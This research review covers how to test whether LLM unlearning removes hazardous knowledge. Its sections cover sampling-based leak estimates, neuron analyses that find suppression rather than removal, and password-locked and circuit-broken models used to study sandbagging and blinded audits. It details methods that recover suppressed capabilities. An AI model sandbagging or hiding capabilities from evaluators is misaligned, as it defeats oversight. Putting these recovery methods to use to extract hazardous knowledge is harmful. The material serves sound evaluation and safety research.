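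Researchers tested a Llama 2 model that another group had tried to make forget the Harry Potter books. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for that question. With greedy decoding, the knowledge appeared to be gone. When they sampled 1,024 answers per question, the upper limit on the leak rate exceeded 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. A limit that high requires about 80 leaks, so these leaks were not especially rare. However, the experiment did not compare the results with those of a model that had not been trained on the books, and some of the keywords may have been lucky guesses.

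When an answer can leak part of the information, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that it reveals more than a chosen share x. The bound is the observed proportion of such answers plus √(ln(1/α) / 2n). It holds for every x at once, but with their sample size the added term is 4.7 percentage points, about ten times the smallest limit for yes-or-no leaks. A tester looking for rare leaks can therefore get a tighter bound by deciding in advance what counts as a leak and counting the answers that qualify.

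All of these limits apply to one fixed wording of a prompt, as Scholten and colleagues acknowledge.

### Counting the worst of k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues defined leak@k to measure what a persistent user could obtain. It is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. When answers are scored only as leak or no leak, it equals the probability of at least one leak in k tries.

To estimate it, they draw n answers, with n larger than k, and count the c that leak. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers would include at least one leak:

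1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 200 answers leak, the estimate for 64 tries is 54 per cent. The estimator is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average over many repetitions. It is still only an estimate. If none of the 200 answers leaks, it gives zero for every k, although the data would allow a p of 1.5 per cent, at which 128 tries leak with a probability of 85 per cent.

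Their most informative experiment tested a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The model answered each of 400 questions about the authors to be forgotten 200 times, and a second model judged whether each answer implied the correct answer. The table gives the average over questions, in per cent.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
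| Original | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 28.8 | 60.2 |
| PMC | 1.0 | 7.0 | 14.9 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The retrained reference in the second row had never seen these authors, yet within 128 tries it "leaked" the answer to 62 per cent of the questions. It must have been guessing, which is not hard when the question is what genre somebody writes in. In another test, on news articles, one of a retrained model's 64 answers correctly gave 669 as the new number of Polish bus route 666. The rise with k therefore cannot by itself support Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all existing methods fail to make models forget, because models that never learned the answers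 show a rise too.

The excess over the retrained reference is better evidence. The NPO model is 31 per cent of the way from the reference to the original model with one sampled answer, and 47 per cent with 128. For gradient ascent, the figures are 77 and 81 per cent. Both models seem to retain some of what they were meant to unlearn, and repeated sampling makes this easier to see for NPO.

The last two models leak far less than the reference, so they avoid the right answer more than a model that had never learned it would. This supports the ordinary-test claim but counts against the retraining claim. RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues introduced, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaking answers to the forget set. The RULE model was therefore trained on the same questions later used to test it, and its 4.1 per cent may not carry over to other questions about the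 same authors.

The results also depend on the service's sampling settings. Temperature flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, while top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen share. The table's results come from sampling without discarding any tokens. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set top-p to 0.2, leaks on TOFU hardly increased with k, even at a high temperature. A company that controls the settings can reduce leaks this way, but someone who has downloaded the weights can choose their own settings.

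Multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to this kind of test because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 99 per cent chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 tries. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also collected free-text answers to the WMDP biology questions and had another model grade them. When sampling was highly random, the RMU model leaked more as the number of samples, k, increased. Otherwise it barely leaked. The NPO model produced gibberish and leaked nothing.

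### Near-zero leak rates from a gate

In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), Li, Duan and colleagues report almost no leaks for a system called ARIA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model writes, a sparse autoencoder converts its activations into a long list of features, few of them active at once, and passes these to a small detector. If the system detects the forbidden subject, it answers "I don't know".

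The repeated-sampling test used the WMDP cybersecurity questions and two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. A question counted as leaked if any of its sampled answers gave the correct option. With 16 answers per question, neither model leaked. With 64, one model leaked on 0.25 per cent of questions and the other still leaked on none.

Random guessing would have succeeded on practically every question within 64 tries, so these figures show that the gate blocked nearly all answers, right or wrong. They don't measure what the models know. The models knew little even before the gate was added, when they scored about 32 to 33 per cent. In a separate test on TOFU, the gated model's answers were clearly distinguishable from those of a retrained reference (p = 0.0001). Li, Duan and colleagues state that anyone with access to the weights can simply remove the detector.

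### Scattered and concentrated leaks

An average leak rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that every prompt leaks once in a thousand tries, or that one prompt in a thousand always leaks and the rest never do. If a tester draws prompts at random from a large pool and takes one answer from each, she cannot tell these cases apart, however many prompts she tries. Each answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in both cases, so the number of leaks follows the same distribution.

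A second answer to the same prompt separates them. If prompt i leaks with probability pᵢ, both answers leak with probability pᵢ², and the average over prompts is

E(p²) = (average of p)² + variance of p.

Suppose each prompt is asked twice. If every prompt has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, the variance across prompts is zero and one prompt in a million leaks both times. If one prompt in a thousand always leaks, one in a thousand leaks both times. The tester can save effort by repeating only the prompts that leaked the first time.

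| | Every prompt leaks 0.1% of the time | One prompt in 1,000 always leaks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one leak from 1,000 random prompts, one answer each | 63% | 63% |
| At least one leak from 1,000 answers to one random prompt | 63% | 0.1% |
| A prompt that has leaked once leaks again on the next try | 0.1% | 100% |

Limiting how often a user can retry helps against scattered leaks. Concentrated leaks call for finding the prompts that cause them, which an attacker may also be searching for.

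Real models lie between these extremes. For a given average, the share of questions that leak within k tries is largest when all questions have the same leak rate, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more and more slowly as p grows. At PMC's average of 1.0 per cent, equal rates would make 72 per cent of questions leak within 128 tries, but only 14.9 per cent did, so its leaks were concentrated in relatively few questions. LoUK's leaks were more spread out. With a single answer per question, it leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO, but it was more likely to leak at least once in 128 answers. A developer who ranked the two by their average would therefore have chosen the one more likely to leak to a persistent user.

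The average leak rate can also stay nearly the same while the rates for individual questions change a lot. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the NPO model leaked on 19 per cent of the questions under greedy decoding and averaged 20.5 per cent under sampling. But questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding now leaked 10.7 per cent of the time, and those that had leaked did so only 62.4 per cent of the time. Some of the new leaks were probably guesses, since switching to sampling also raised the retrained reference's average from 8.3 to 16.8 per cent.

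Drawing more answers per prompt does not make up for testing too few prompts. The 80,000 answers in the TOFU experiment give precise estimates of leakage, but only for the 400 questions tested. If a tester chose 400 prompts at random and none leaked, up to 0.75 per cent of the prompts in the pool could still leak every time, however many answers the tester drew per prompt.

### Estimating leaks too rare to sample

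When p is one in 10,000, 500 ordinary answers will all be clean about 95 per cent of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate such a rate from 500 answers. The method alters the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples from that, and corrects for the alteration. If P(y) is the probability that the real model writes answer y and Q(y) is the probability that the unsafe version does, then

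p = average over answers from the unsafe version of [leak(y) · P(y)/Q(y)],

where leak(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that the unsafe version writes a thousand times as often as the real model counts for a thousandth of a leak. This technique, called importance sampling, works poorly if the real model's harmful answers differ from those the unsafe version tends to write. A few answers with huge weights then dominate the estimate, or the sample misses them altogether.

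Rare prompts present a different problem, because a service may receive millions of prompts that no tester has seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst of them from a small test. They first measured the probability that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, even if that probability was tiny. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The highest probability among n prompts should be roughly Q(n).

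They transform this level into a score, ψ = −log(−log Q(n)), and assume that for large n the score rises linearly with log n. This means −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in big samples behave. They fit the line to the ten highest-scoring test prompts and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 leaks with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its previous size. It should shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67, 1.78 and then 1.19. The forecast leak rates are therefore 0.2 per cent for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5 per cent for the worst in a million.

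Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Many of these misses involved very small probabilities, and in absolute terms the average errors were below two percentage points. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared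 with 34 per cent for the straight-line method.

They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n prompts draws the behaviour when each gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

From 1,000 test prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. This risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to work. In a smaller, more realistic trial, full answers were sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

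These experiments tested models trained to refuse, so the forecasts may not be as accurate for unlearned ones. An unlearned model might also produce the right words by guessing. A developer could check for this by making the same forecast for a model that never learned the subject.

The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who did not react to the model's answers, and they note that real adversaries may adapt. An attacker who finds a prompt that works 1 per cent of the time can repeat it 300 times for a 95 per cent chance of success, whereas the aggregate formula assumes that prompt is tried only once. Once attackers reword or share such prompts, incoming prompts no longer resemble the test set. Ordinary users can cause a similar shift by using the model in new ways. Jones and colleagues suggest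 updating the forecast from live traffic, so that a company that runs the model itself could notice such changes as they happen.

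## Looking behind low scores: 23 unlearned models and the TRIAGE evaluation

Sampling can find knowledge only if some of it reaches the model's answers. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models can appear to forget without resisting recovery, which researchers found by changing the questions and choosing their prompts strategically. But a model that doesn't reveal the knowledge under any prompt may still contain it, and anyone with the weights can look for it more directly.

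Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this for public unlearned models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. The news site Infobae reports that they examined 23 models using the 1,987 WMDP cybersecurity questions. On the standard multiple-choice test, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance while their general performance held up.

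Shone and Dunlap then compared the probability that each model gives to the full text of each possible answer. A language model gives a text a probability one token at a time, so

log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token t | question, earlier tokens of the answer).

The answer with the highest probability ranks first. The ranking can stay correct even if the model would almost never write any of the answers. Suppose an unlearned model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and each wrong answer one in a hundred million. A prompt will almost always produce something else, probably gibberish, but the right answer still ranks first.

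According to Infobae, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Ranking at random would put the right answer first on about a quarter of them. Feng and colleagues had found the opposite pattern after recovery attacks, when models picked the right letter but did not produce the right text. The two results are compatible. To answer by letter, a model has to connect an answer with its label, and unlearning could break that link while leaving the model able to rank the right answer first. A score well above chance by either method is evidence that some knowledge remains.

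A quarter may be too low a baseline, though. An unlearned model is an altered copy of the original, so it shares the original's biases. If the right answer is the shortest of the four or has the most ordinary wording, both models may rank it first for that reason rather than through any cybersecurity knowledge. Including only questions the original got right makes such cases more common. The better baseline is the share for a model that never learned the subject, a control that recovery tests also need.

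Ranking four given answers is also much easier than planning an attack. Infobae notes that the study did not test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack, or cover Anthropic's commercial models. The figure of 14 out of 23 is not a failure rate for unlearning in general, because the models were ones that happened to be public.

### How unlearning hides an answer

Shone and Dunlap looked for the cause in individual neurons. In their account, a neuron adds its activation, multiplied by one fixed vector, to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. If the stream is x, a layer's neurons change it to

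x + Σ aᵢwᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its fixed vector. A neuron that fires 50 times as strongly adds 50 times as much of its vector, and the later layers have to find the answer underneath.

This is roughly what happens in the models that do best on the standard test. Infobae describes how, after unlearning, some of their neurons fire 20 to 100 times as strongly on cybersecurity text but stay weak on other text. The extra activity disrupts the calculation of the answer but leaves the knowledge in place. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on some behaviour. Here the trigger is the subject of the text, and the behaviour is failing to answer. RMU's training objective rewards something very similar.

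The WMDP benchmark may favour methods of this kind. Developers unlearn a collection of texts, called the forget set, but WMDP's questions cover the whole subject. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 facts about attacking computers and the forget set contains 300 of them. A method that perfectly erased those 300 would leave 700, so the model would still score well and the method would appear to have failed. A trigger that responds to anything about cybersecurity would suppress all 1,000 and appear to have succeeded. Infobae reports that the researchers similarly concluded that a technique that really erased the information might do badly on current tests.

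With gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, the model instead seems to calculate the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), adds that the neurons involved were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning raised their activity by a factor of 3 to 50, or by several hundred for TAR. Because these neurons respond to so many kinds of text, the damage extends to text unrelated to cybersecurity.

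### Restoring a few dozen neurons

If a small number of neurons suppress the answers, restoring those neurons to their state before unlearning should bring the answers back. A model in the study had about 460,000 neurons. 凤凰网 reports that in several models the researchers restored only a few dozen, about one in ten thousand, and some of the suppressed answers returned to first place. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

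The random control shows that the choice of neurons mattered. But it is fairly easy to pass if the random neurons came from the whole model, because unlearning had probably left most of them almost unchanged. A stricter control would restore neurons that had changed as much as the chosen ones but do not respond to cybersecurity. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a project on six unlearned versions of Llama 3, similarly compares each attempt to cancel a direction of activity with a matched control and several random ones.

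Another possible objection is that the restored neurons, which come from the original model, might bring back the missing facts. A few dozen neurons contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, more than enough to store the answers to 1,987 questions. But a neuron that fires on nearly all cybersecurity text is unlikely to store hundreds of separate facts, and another experiment avoids the problem by putting no original neurons back. In models unlearned by two methods called K-FADE and CUT, the activations on cybersecurity questions had all shifted in one direction. According to 凤凰网, cancelling that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

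Those starting figures are all below half. If they refer to the same questions as the main count, the K-FADE and CUT models were among the nine in which the right answer did not rank first on most questions. Someone who looked only at the ranking might have concluded that these models had lost the knowledge, but a single subtraction restored most of it.

With RMU, the score recovered by such a subtraction depends heavily on how it is done. Averaging the difference between the original and the unlearned model's activations over a set of hazardous prompts gives an estimate of the direction in which RMU pushes Zephyr's activations. Stopping the unlearned model from using that direction makes its answers coherent again. It also closes about 71 per cent of the gap between the two models' scores on the WMDP biology questions and 45 per cent of the gap on the cybersecurity questions. Łucki and colleagues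 recovered the whole biology score by cancelling a separate pattern in each layer of the same model, so the remaining 29 per cent of the biology gap reflected a limit of the single-direction method rather than knowledge that RMU had removed.

### What TRIAGE measures

Looking at individual neurons can explain how a particular model hides an answer. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ask a broader question: did unlearning change the model mainly where it was supposed to? They compare three kinds of text:

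- the forget text, on the subject to be unlearned
- adjacent text, on harmless parts of the same field
- generic text, from Wikipedia

For each kind, they measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to each of its weights. If L(x) is the loss on text x and θᵢ is one weight, the sensitivity is

Fᵢ = the mean over texts of (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)².

A large Fᵢ means that a small change in the weight would noticeably alter how well the model predicts such text. Listing Fᵢ for all the weights examined gives one vector F for the original model and another, F′, for the unlearned one. The change is then

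Δ = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖,

expressed as a percentage. Ataee and Triantafillou also measure the curvature of the loss, but they use only Δ to sort models into four classes. They apply these rules in order:

1. No effect: Δ is below 1.5 per cent on all three kinds of text.
2. Globally destructive: Δ on generic text is above 1 per cent and at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two values.
3. Partly localised: Δ is larger on the forget text than on adjacent text.
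4. Mostly collateral damage: Δ is at least as large on adjacent text as on the forget text.

They chose the three-quarters threshold after seeing the results, because the ratio was never between 0.66 and 0.85 in the 65 cases where unlearning had changed a model on WMDP.

They also ran a matched evaluation, which applies the same three-way division to ordinary test scores. The forget questions come from WMDP biology and cybersecurity, and the adjacent questions from the virology, college biology and computer security parts of MMLU. The table gives results for six of the 12 methods they tried on a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights. The last two columns show how much of the original accuracy each method removed. All figures are percentages.

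| Method | Class | Δ, forget text | Δ, adjacent text | Δ, generic text | Accuracy lost, forget questions | Accuracy lost, adjacent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No effect | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| RMU | Partly localised | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Adaptive-RMU | Mostly collateral damage | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| NPO | Mostly collateral damage | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
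| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Mostly collateral damage | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | 55.1 | 57.4 |

Across all 12 methods, selectivity measured by test scores was practically uncorrelated with selectivity measured by sensitivity (r = −0.13). NPO looks fairly selective on test scores, since it lowered the model's accuracy more on the forget questions than on the adjacent ones. By sensitivity, however, it changed the model about twice as much on adjacent text as on forget text. DPO shows the same conflict more strongly.

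Ataee and Triantafillou leave open which measure to believe when the two disagree. The internal change may have no practical consequence, or the questions may have missed some damage. Their fluency check supports the second explanation for NPO and DPO. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose on adjacent text by a factor of about 10³⁰ with NPO and 10²⁸ with DPO, but hardly changed on generic text. Such a model may still pick the right option out of four, but it has practically lost the ability to predict ordinary harmless writing about biology or computer security. Perplexity is much simpler to measure than the sensitivity of every weight, so a tester who only wants to find this kind of damage could start with it.

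Some of the classifications are uncertain. RMU is classed as partly localised because 7.05 is larger than 6.04, but the margin of error on 6.04 is 1.19, so the order could easily be due to chance. The difference between RMU and Adaptive-RMU may therefore mean little. For gradient ascent, the margin of error on generic text is larger than the figure itself, but it is still safe to conclude that the method wrecked the model, because perplexity on generic text rose about a thousandfold and general accuracy fell sharply.

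A method's class also depends on the model. RMU had no effect by this measure on Qwen3 (32 billion weights), was partly localised on two Llama models, and caused mostly collateral damage on Zephyr. A developer therefore cannot choose a method based on its class on a different model.

### Damage and recovery

Ataee and Triantafillou then gave the unlearned Llama models a fixed amount of further training and measured how much accuracy returned on the forget questions. The three models in the no-effect class gained at most 0.6 percentage points, because they had lost almost nothing. The five that had changed a lot on the forget text but little on generic text gained 5.9 to 30.2 points. Three of the globally destroyed models gained at most 1.2 points.

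The gains of 27.4 points for RMU and 30.2 for Adaptive-RMU are probably close to all the accuracy those models had lost. Gradient ascent cut accuracy on the forget questions by 55.1 per cent, to about chance. If chance was 25 per cent, the original model must have scored about 56 per cent. In that case, RMU lowered the score by about 27 points and Adaptive-RMU by about 30.

The models in the no-effect class also partly check whether the training taught the answers. They received the same training and hardly improved, so it evidently contained few answers that an intact model didn't already have. The training could still have retaught the unlearned models some facts that intact models had never lost.

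Among the 11 models in this analysis, those with a larger sensitivity change on the forget text tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.03). The no-effect models may account for part of this correlation. They had small sensitivity changes and had lost nothing to recover, which would produce some correlation even if the measure were otherwise unrelated to hidden knowledge.

Resistance to recovery is not enough to establish removal, because destroyed models can resist recovery too. Gradient ascent left a collapsed model that could no longer answer general questions either. Since almost nothing came back after the attack, gradient ascent did better than RMU on resistance to recovery. A developer who reported only the scores on the forget questions, before and after the attack, could present a broken model as robust unlearning.

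General repair can also be mistaken for the return of hidden knowledge. Another destroyed model gained 16.5 points on the forget questions under further training, but its general accuracy rose from 26.3 to 54.5 per cent at the same time. With the usual correction for guessing, that is a rise from about 2 to about 39 per cent. Much of the gain on the forget questions therefore came from the model regaining the ability to answer questions of any kind.

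If the training repaired general damage without supplying the hazardous answers, the unlearning method had left those answers in the weights, where the damage made them unusable along with everything else. We cannot conclude from the 16.5 points that the method had specifically hidden the hazardous subject and that the training lifted this suppression. To distinguish general repair from lifted suppression, a tester needs to report general accuracy alongside every recovery result.

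### When a search finds nothing

Evidence from inside a model can show that information was not removed. If cancelling one direction of the model's internal activity makes hundreds of right answers rank first, and the procedure could not have supplied those answers, the weights must contain the information. One successful method is enough to show this, even if ten others failed.

A failed search proves much less than a successful one. Li and colleagues used classifiers to look for answers inside RMU models and found almost none, but RMU had added a lot of noise to the activations the classifiers used. Later researchers removed the noise and recovered the answers.

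TRIAGE has a similar limitation. On TOFU, most unlearning runs barely changed the sensitivity of the Llama and Zephyr models. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that unlearning could have failed, or it could have worked and needed only a tiny change because the model had learned the invented facts in a short round of fine-tuning. They also don't claim that a large change shows removal, since suppression can change sensitivity just as much. The measure also depends on the text used to calculate it, so it may miss knowledge that only a different style of prompt would bring out.

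Neurons may not give a complete picture either. Shone and Dunlap argue that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, and others have recently made similar claims. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. His reason is that a neuron may do something else in combination with others. A fact that seems to have been unlearned could therefore survive in a combination of neurons that nobody examined.

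That is a real possibility, because a model seems to spread each fact over many neurons that also have other functions. Inc. Russia's account of the study says this is why deleting some knowledge completely may damage useful abilities, but adds that the results do not prove complete removal impossible. The results apply to the models and methods tested. In the nine models where the right answer did not rank first on most questions, the knowledge may have been removed wherever no other method has recovered the answers. Removal is more likely if those methods would have found the knowledge had it still been there.

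## Password-locked models: checking whether tests find a capability known to be there

When a recovery test on an unlearned model finds nothing, either the capability is gone or the test missed it. Measuring how often a test misses requires models that are known to have the capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contains a password, and to answer like a much weaker model when it does not. The experimenters can use the password to confirm that the capability is still there. A tester then tries to bring it out without the password, and each failure is a miss.

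A locked model is therefore a known case of suppression without removal. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that a failed attempt at unlearning could produce something similar by accident. (Sandbagging means that a model performs below its real ability on a test.)

For most tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues used a model with seven billion weights, which they had first made as good at the task as they could. The poor answers it learned to imitate came from a model with one billion weights. The four main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They set aside 30 per cent of the problems for attempts to recover the capability and 20 per cent for scoring the result.

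### How much training brought the capability back

The main recovery method was further training on good answers, none of which contained the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model much less to learn from than a full worked solution.

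Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. A tester may therefore not need demonstrations of the most dangerous task, although transfer between MMLU subjects was uneven.

Recovery fell short in three situations. One was the faulty programs, where scores never reached the level that the password gave. Greenblatt and colleagues closed most of that gap by training on answers from their own best model instead of the reference explanations, so the shortfall came largely from the demonstrations.

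Weak demonstrations caused a more general problem. A locked model trained on answers from an older, less able model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own real ability, however many answers it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3 that used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem is worst when the model being tested is more capable than anyone available to write the demonstrations.

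Testers who can recognise a good answer but cannot write one can let the model produce many answers, mark each right or wrong, and reinforce the right ones. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded. A model locked by imitating the one-billion-weight model was so bad at mathematics that it produced too few right answers to learn from. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that reward-based training similarly failed on programming tasks with a strongly locked model, although training on demonstrations fully recovered its capability.

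### Sturdier locks

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Hofstätter and colleagues, added a harder case called circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but on programming only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken kind. Because fine-tuning changes the model, it can expose a lock that holds against every prompt.

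Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured recovery as a share of the gap between a model's locked score and its score with the password. On eleven password-locked models, fine-tuning recovered between 90 and 103 per cent of the gap. Recovery can exceed 100 per cent because training may also improve the model. On a circuit-broken model they built next, fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent, although the password still brought accuracy to within four points of the original level. A tester who had tried fine-tuning only on ordinary locks would have greatly overestimated how reliably it recovers locked capabilities.

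Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several methods on models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows percentage accuracy after each attempt. "Base" and "chat" are two versions of the same Mistral model.

| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
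|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning the model's reply for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on the ordinary locks, which seems to contradict Le and colleagues. The amount of training may explain much of the difference. In their main comparison, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The two circuit-broken models also gave very different results, so even knowing the type of lock is not enough to predict which test will work.

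Small random changes to the weights, or noise, may disrupt the suppression before they damage the capability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), noise raised the scores of both password-locked models tested. But Le and colleagues later recovered no more than 3 per cent of the gap this way on any of their eleven models. A method that has worked on two password-locked models may therefore still miss the hidden capability in most others.

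Scoring can also make a test that missed a capability appear to have found it. Le and colleagues edited the internal activity of the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game* and recovered 89 per cent of the gap when they scored only the model's choice of letter. But much of the text it wrote was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35 per cent when they required coherent answers.

### Misses and false alarms in a blinded test

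In all these experiments, the testers knew that the models were locked. Real evaluators do not know whether a model is locked, and they also need to avoid suspecting models that hide nothing. Taylor and colleagues therefore gave a team of testers five models without saying which were locked. Two were locked and three were not. One of the locked models, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, while the other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of computer security exercises.

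After 160 person-hours of reading answers, trying prompts and examining internal activity, the testers had judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected Oak and all three harmless models, and cleared only Cedar. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they had judged two of the five correctly. They caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but lost confidence in their verdict on Oak.

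Training on a single demonstration of the tested task was the most useful method. It fully restored Cedar. The testers ran out of time to try it on Oak, but later work showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the security exercises by about 35 percentage points. Greenblatt and colleagues had found encouraging transfer between subjects, but training Oak on other tasks did not help. Oak already did well on those tasks, so there was probably little suppression for the training to undo.

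The same training also improved some harmless models. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the testers continued to suspect it. If they had treated only gains of at least 20 points as suspicious, they would have avoided this mistake but risked missing a mild lock.

Whether an alarm is false depends on whether the tester is looking for a planted lock or for any capability that ordinary testing missed. A harmless model that gains 10 points may have had the ability all along and used it badly, in which case the alarm is false only if the tester was looking for a lock. The test can also teach the ability. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. To measure how often a test wrongly indicates that a capability was already present, a tester therefore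 needs the same never-trained control as in a recovery test.

### What a clean result is worth

A tester who knows both error rates can calculate how likely a model is to have a hidden capability when the test finds none. Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of planted capabilities and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of models that lack them. She applies it to 1,000 models, half of which have a hidden capability. The test misses 50 of the 500 models that have one and clears 475 of the 500 that do not. So 50 of the 525 cleared models, or about 10 per cent, have a hidden capability.

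If the test finds only half of the planted capabilities, it misses 250. The probability is then 250/725, or about 34 per cent.

In general, let π be the probability of presence before the test, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

The starting probability matters as much as the test. The table keeps f at 5 per cent.

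| Probability before the test | After a clean result, d = 90% | After a clean result, d = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 90% | 49% | 83% |

A developer whose unlearning method usually leaves the knowledge in the weights should start near the bottom row, where even the better test is inconclusive.

The detection rate matters much less when the test raises an alarm. If the probability that the capability is present starts at 50 per cent, an alarm raises it to 95 per cent with the better test and 91 per cent with the weaker one. But if the false-alarm rate were 30 per cent, an alarm from the better test would raise it only to 75 per cent.

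These calculations treat the error rates as known, but estimating them precisely would take many planted models. If a test finds nine out of ten planted capabilities, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent. A clean result could then lower a starting probability of 50 per cent to anything from 32 per cent to almost zero. If the test found 90 out of 100, the probability would fall to between about 5 and 16 per cent. Taylor and colleagues had ten models, including those from a practice round, and say this is too few to estimate detection rates.

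The average detection rate also depends on which locks the tester includes. If a test finds every ordinary lock but only one in five of a sturdier kind, its detection rate is 92 per cent when a tenth of the planted models have the sturdier lock and 60 per cent when half do. For a model that could only have the sturdier kind, a clean result lowers the probability that it is locked from 50 per cent to 46 per cent. Repeating the test would not help if it misses the same locks every time, but a second method would help to the extent that it finds locks the first one misses.

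### Whether planted suppression resembles real unlearning

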